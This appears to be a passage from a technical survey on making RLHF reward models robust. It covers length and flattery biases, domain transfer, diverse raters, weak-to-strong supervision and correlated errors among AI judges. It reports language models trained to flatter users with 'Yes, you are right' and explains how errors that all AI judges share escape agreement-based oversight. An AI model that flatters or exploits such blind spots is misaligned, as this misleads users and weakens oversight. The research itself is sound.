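Developers often show raters a prompt with two responses and record which response each rater prefers. A reward model learns from these choices to give every response a score, and the developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. In the usual version, the reward model r predicts that a rater will prefer response y₁ to response y₂ with probability

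1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])),

where x is the prompt. A response that scores one point higher than the other should therefore win 73% of the time.

Here the input X is the prompt with its two responses, and the recorded label Y is the rater's choice. The true target Z is which response is better by the standard the developers care about. Each rater, AI judge or version of the guidelines is an environment. A standard reward model is a domain-agnostic predictor, because its input does not identify the environment.

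### Removing a preference for length or flattery

Raters may favour long or flattering responses regardless of quality. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty when the distribution of the reward model's scores differs between, for example, short and long responses. This applies plain feature matching to the scores, with ranges of length in place of hospitals. A conditional version compares the distributions separately within the preferred and the rejected responses.

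In one test, the user suggested the correct answer but expressed doubt. Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right" to the preferred response 80% of the time and to the rejected one 20%. They trained a language model with each reward model and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. The language model trained with an ordinary reward model used the phrase in all 50 responses for 92.7% of prompts. The plain penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%.

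The labels in this test still favoured correct answers, and only the phrase's link to them was artificial. But if raters are biased, the conditional penalty can penalise even a perfect reward model. Suppose half of all responses are good, whatever their length, and raters approve every good response but also 40% of the poor long ones. Only 71% of the approved long responses are then good, compared with all of the approved short ones. A perfect reward model would score these two groups differently and so incur the penalty.

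The plain penalty allows the perfect reward model in this case. But if 60% of long responses and 40% of short ones really are good, it penalises a model for correctly scoring long responses higher on average. As in Wang and Veitch's experiments with shape and colour, the right condition depends on how the data arose.

Results on reviews also varied. Wang and colleagues selected training data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. On restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty raised accuracy from 59–79% to 97–99%. On film reviews, it lowered average accuracy from about 74% to 59%, while the plain penalty raised it to 88%.

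Later methods also reduce the influence of length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that average rewards on mathematical reasoning hardly change with length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length ranges. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the best method's scores still had a correlation of 0.468 with length. Some questions need long answers, so neither figure shows how much influence length should have. The developer also has to name the suspect feature in advance, whereas IRM was designed to find it.

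### Transferring one standard to new text

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use feature matching to transfer a reward model to a domain with no preference labels. Their method learns from labelled source data while making the features of source and target texts hard to tell apart. They prove that

error in the target domain ≤ error in the source domain + a multiple of the distance between the two input distributions.

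Wu and Choudhury assume that the same true reward applies in both domains, so this bound has no term for disagreement between the labelling rules, unlike the similar bound by Zhao and colleagues.

Most of their tests satisfy this assumption by design. They translated English questions and answers into Korean, Thai and Chinese but kept the original preference labels, and average accuracy on the translations rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. In another test, they rewrote informal posts in a formal style for training and tested on the originals, and accuracy rose from 67.1% to 70.3%.

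The labelling task changed more in a test where a model trained on scores for fragments of student essays had to predict scores for whole essays. Feature matching raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.508 to 0.556, while a model trained on whole-essay scores reached 0.855. The large remaining gap could reflect different grading standards, but whole essays also differ from fragments in length and structure.

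Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that matching can align the wrong things. Suppose the task is to find the odd one out, which is a vegetable among fruits in the source domain and a fruit among vegetables in the target domain. The model could give fruits in one domain the same features as vegetables in the other and still learn the rule "not fruit".

### When raters want different things

Suppose 60% of raters always choose the shorter response and 40% always choose the longer one. A reward model whose input doesn't identify the rater can predict at most 60% of their choices. IRM would discard length because the relation between length and the label reverses between raters. But these raters choose based on length, so it is not a spurious feature here.

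Standard methods do not represent such differences. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) notes that they assume everyone has the same preferences and combine ratings, for example by majority vote. According to *PEBS* (2026), a reward model trained on pooled ratings fits an average rater who matches no individual annotator.

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) use the worst-case objective of Group DRO to train a language model directly on preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. They give more weight to groups with high losses, and they include the group in the prompt so that the model can answer differently for each one.

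The experiment used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. The most popular answer in a country counted as preferred, and a random alternative as rejected. The method had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country than its standard version did. The same five countries appeared in training and testing, so the experiment does not show how the method would work in other countries.

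A worst-case objective can also concentrate on a group whose choices are unpredictable. If a group's raters choose at random, the model's average log loss on their choices is at least 0.69, whatever it learns. Training would then neglect any group with a lower loss, even if the model could do much better on that group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) instead sets a separate benchmark for each group, which could avoid this problem.

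Other methods adapt to individual raters. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) gives user u the reward

r_u(x, y) = Σ_k w_uk · r_k(x, y),

where all users share the basic reward functions r_k and only the weights w_uk are personal. A new user therefore has to supply only enough comparisons to estimate a few weights. The study used data from about 1,500 people and tested on users and prompts that were both absent from the main training set. This is a stricter test than the sentiment experiment in which the same annotators appeared in training and testing. However, an AI judge decided which of the resulting responses were better, not the users themselves.

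*PEBS* gives each rater a personal scale and offset, and pulls them towards the average when the rater has supplied little data. It needs a stable identifier for each rater. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) tested adaptation to new raters, but some of its experiments used publicly available reward models instead of people.

Real preferences may be harder to learn. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models for personalised responses reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, and trained annotators agreed only moderately with each other. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) adds that a user's hidden goals can influence both the prompts and the feedback. If programmers mostly ask about code and like short answers, a reward model could learn that answers about code should be short, which would not suit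 a beginner.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

People may be unable to judge the work of a very capable model reliably. Weak-to-strong experiments imitate this situation with a small model as the supervisor. Researchers train the small model on correct labels, use it to label new examples, and train a larger model, the student, on those labels. They measure success by

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy),

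where the ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The student can outperform its supervisor because it does not copy every error. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study a simplified setting in which the student inherits errors it can represent and filters out others. In one example, two sets of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

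*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the supervisor labels unfamiliar data. Without a shift, a student trained on ordinary photographs recovered 74% of the gap. On 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and noise, the student did worse than its supervisor, though always by less than two percentage points of accuracy. Some labels were also nearly worthless, since the supervisor identified only about 4% of images correctly under one kind of noise.

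The next table shows results for more natural shifts. The figures are accuracies, except in the last two rows, which show how often another AI model chose the student's responses in a comparison. RAVEN is a method that Jeon and colleagues propose.

| Data labelled by the supervisor | Supervisor | Student, ordinary training | Student, RAVEN | Larger model, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife at new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
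| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images from another period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |
| Reviews by new customers | 68.2% | 68.6% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| US medical exam, after training on an Indian one | 25.7% | 26.0% | 26.5% | 27.6% |
| Harmlessness, after training on helpfulness | 59.8% | 61.4% | 64.0% | 67.0% |
| Human-like replies, after training on summaries | 57.5% | 67.9% | 70.4% | 83.0% |

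Ordinary training beat the supervisor on everything except the satellite images, but most of the gains were small. On harmlessness, the student recovered 22% of the gap, almost the same as the 23% it recovered when the supervisor had been trained on harmlessness. But the shifted test used three times as many training examples, which may have hidden some of the damage from the shift.

In the classification tests, the supervisor is a fixed program. It makes more mistakes after the shift, but it still gives the same image or text the same label as before, like the radiologist who labels films in winter exactly as in summer.

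RAVEN combines several supervisors, in most tests three copies of the same model trained from different random starting points. The student first learns from examples on which they all agree. Training then alternates between updating the student and reweighting the supervisors, giving more weight to those whose labels match the student's current predictions. The method therefore relies on agreement as a sign of accuracy. The most accurate supervisor usually received the highest weight, which Jeon and colleagues explain by assuming that the supervisors' combined predictions resemble those of the best one.

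*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses a theoretical model in which the true labels always follow the same rule. The share of a minority group can differ between the data used to train the supervisor and the data the supervisor labels for the student. The student always beats the supervisor if the two shares match and it gets enough of these labels, but it can fail to do so if the shares differ, even with unlimited labels.

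### An error that every supervisor shares

Suppose three AI judges compare pairs of responses. In each pair, one response is correct, and one of the two sounds more confident. On the easy 80% of questions, every judge picks the correct response. On the other 20%, every judge picks the more confident response, which is correct only 40% of the time.

| Predictor | Agreement with each judge | Correct on easy questions | Correct on hard questions | Correct overall |
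|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the judges | 100% | 100% | 40% | 88% |
| Always picks the correct response | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both predictors have the same relation to the labels of all three judges, so both satisfy the invariance condition. IRM and V-REx therefore select the one with the lower training loss, which copies the judges. ERM and Group DRO also select it. A model trained on two judges would agree perfectly with the third, and its residuals would not differ between judges. If half the questions in deployment were hard, the model's true accuracy would fall to 70%, but it would still agree with every judge on every pair.

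Adding more judges with the same blind spot would not correct the mistakes they share. If each judge also reversed 5% of its choices at random, a majority vote of three would reduce only these random mistakes, to 0.7%.

Li and Cai give a general version of the argument. Let supervisor j's labels be g_j = f + e_j, where f is the true answer and e_j is the error. Adding any function h to f and subtracting it from every e_j leaves all the labels unchanged. So disagreements between supervisors cannot reveal an error they all share, however much unlabelled data is available.

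As with the hospitals' labels, a small random sample of trusted labels can reveal the shared error, since the judges would be wrong on about six of every 50 pairs. All three judges give identical labels in this example, so choosing between them would change nothing, and the trusted labels would have to be used to correct them.

Real AI judges do share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses with reference labels. The judges were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The formula

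n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation, gives them the statistical weight of about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judgements from five smaller models with two styles of prompt were worth about 3.5. Greater independence did not guarantee better decisions, however. Three frontier judges reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, compared with 91.5% for a more varied panel of eleven.

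Mistakes in the reference labels could explain part of this correlation, because accurate judges would all appear to be wrong on the same items. If 4% of the reference labels were wrong and the judges otherwise erred independently, three judges with a measured accuracy of 92% would have an error correlation of about 0.48. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the reference labels barely changed the correlation for the smaller models, but those models made far more errors of their own.

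*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that shared errors are more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors between two kinds of automated judge, though disagreement among the human raters may have contributed to the correlation.

### Experiments that change the labels themselves

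Few experiments deliberately change the labels given to a reward model. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to half of the training pairs. Swapping about 16% of the labels for one model, or 33% for another, halved the average difference in score between preferred and rejected responses. The correlation between score and response length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped. Labels that are half swapped contain no information, so the correlation with length must have come from something else.

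A systematic change did much less harm in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which shifted the ratings used to train a reward model. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark was between 80.8% and 84.6% with the shift, compared with 84.3% without it. One likely reason is that this accuracy, like AUC, depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same if a stricter rater takes one point off every response.

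Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, came closer to testing a natural change of supervision. They trained weak-to-strong reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others with different annotation protocols. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. In one case, the student beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on the original dataset but by only 0.52 on another.

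Their remedy keeps the student's internal features close to those of the pretrained model. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but in one transfer between helpfulness datasets the student still scored 2.61 points below its supervisor. The datasets also differ in prompts and response styles, so Le and colleagues cannot attribute these results to the annotation protocols alone.

The argument that invariant training fails when raters or judges change therefore still rests mostly on an analogy with simpler problems. The experiments on length, flattery and translation test invariance to features of the text, and most of the weak-to-strong experiments change the inputs. Shoeibi and colleagues observe that researchers rarely test weak-supervision methods when the supervision mechanism may drift. A direct test would have raters label the same pairs under two sets of guidelines.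 It would then train ERM, IRM and a guideline-informed model on those labels and compare the models under a third set of guidelines.
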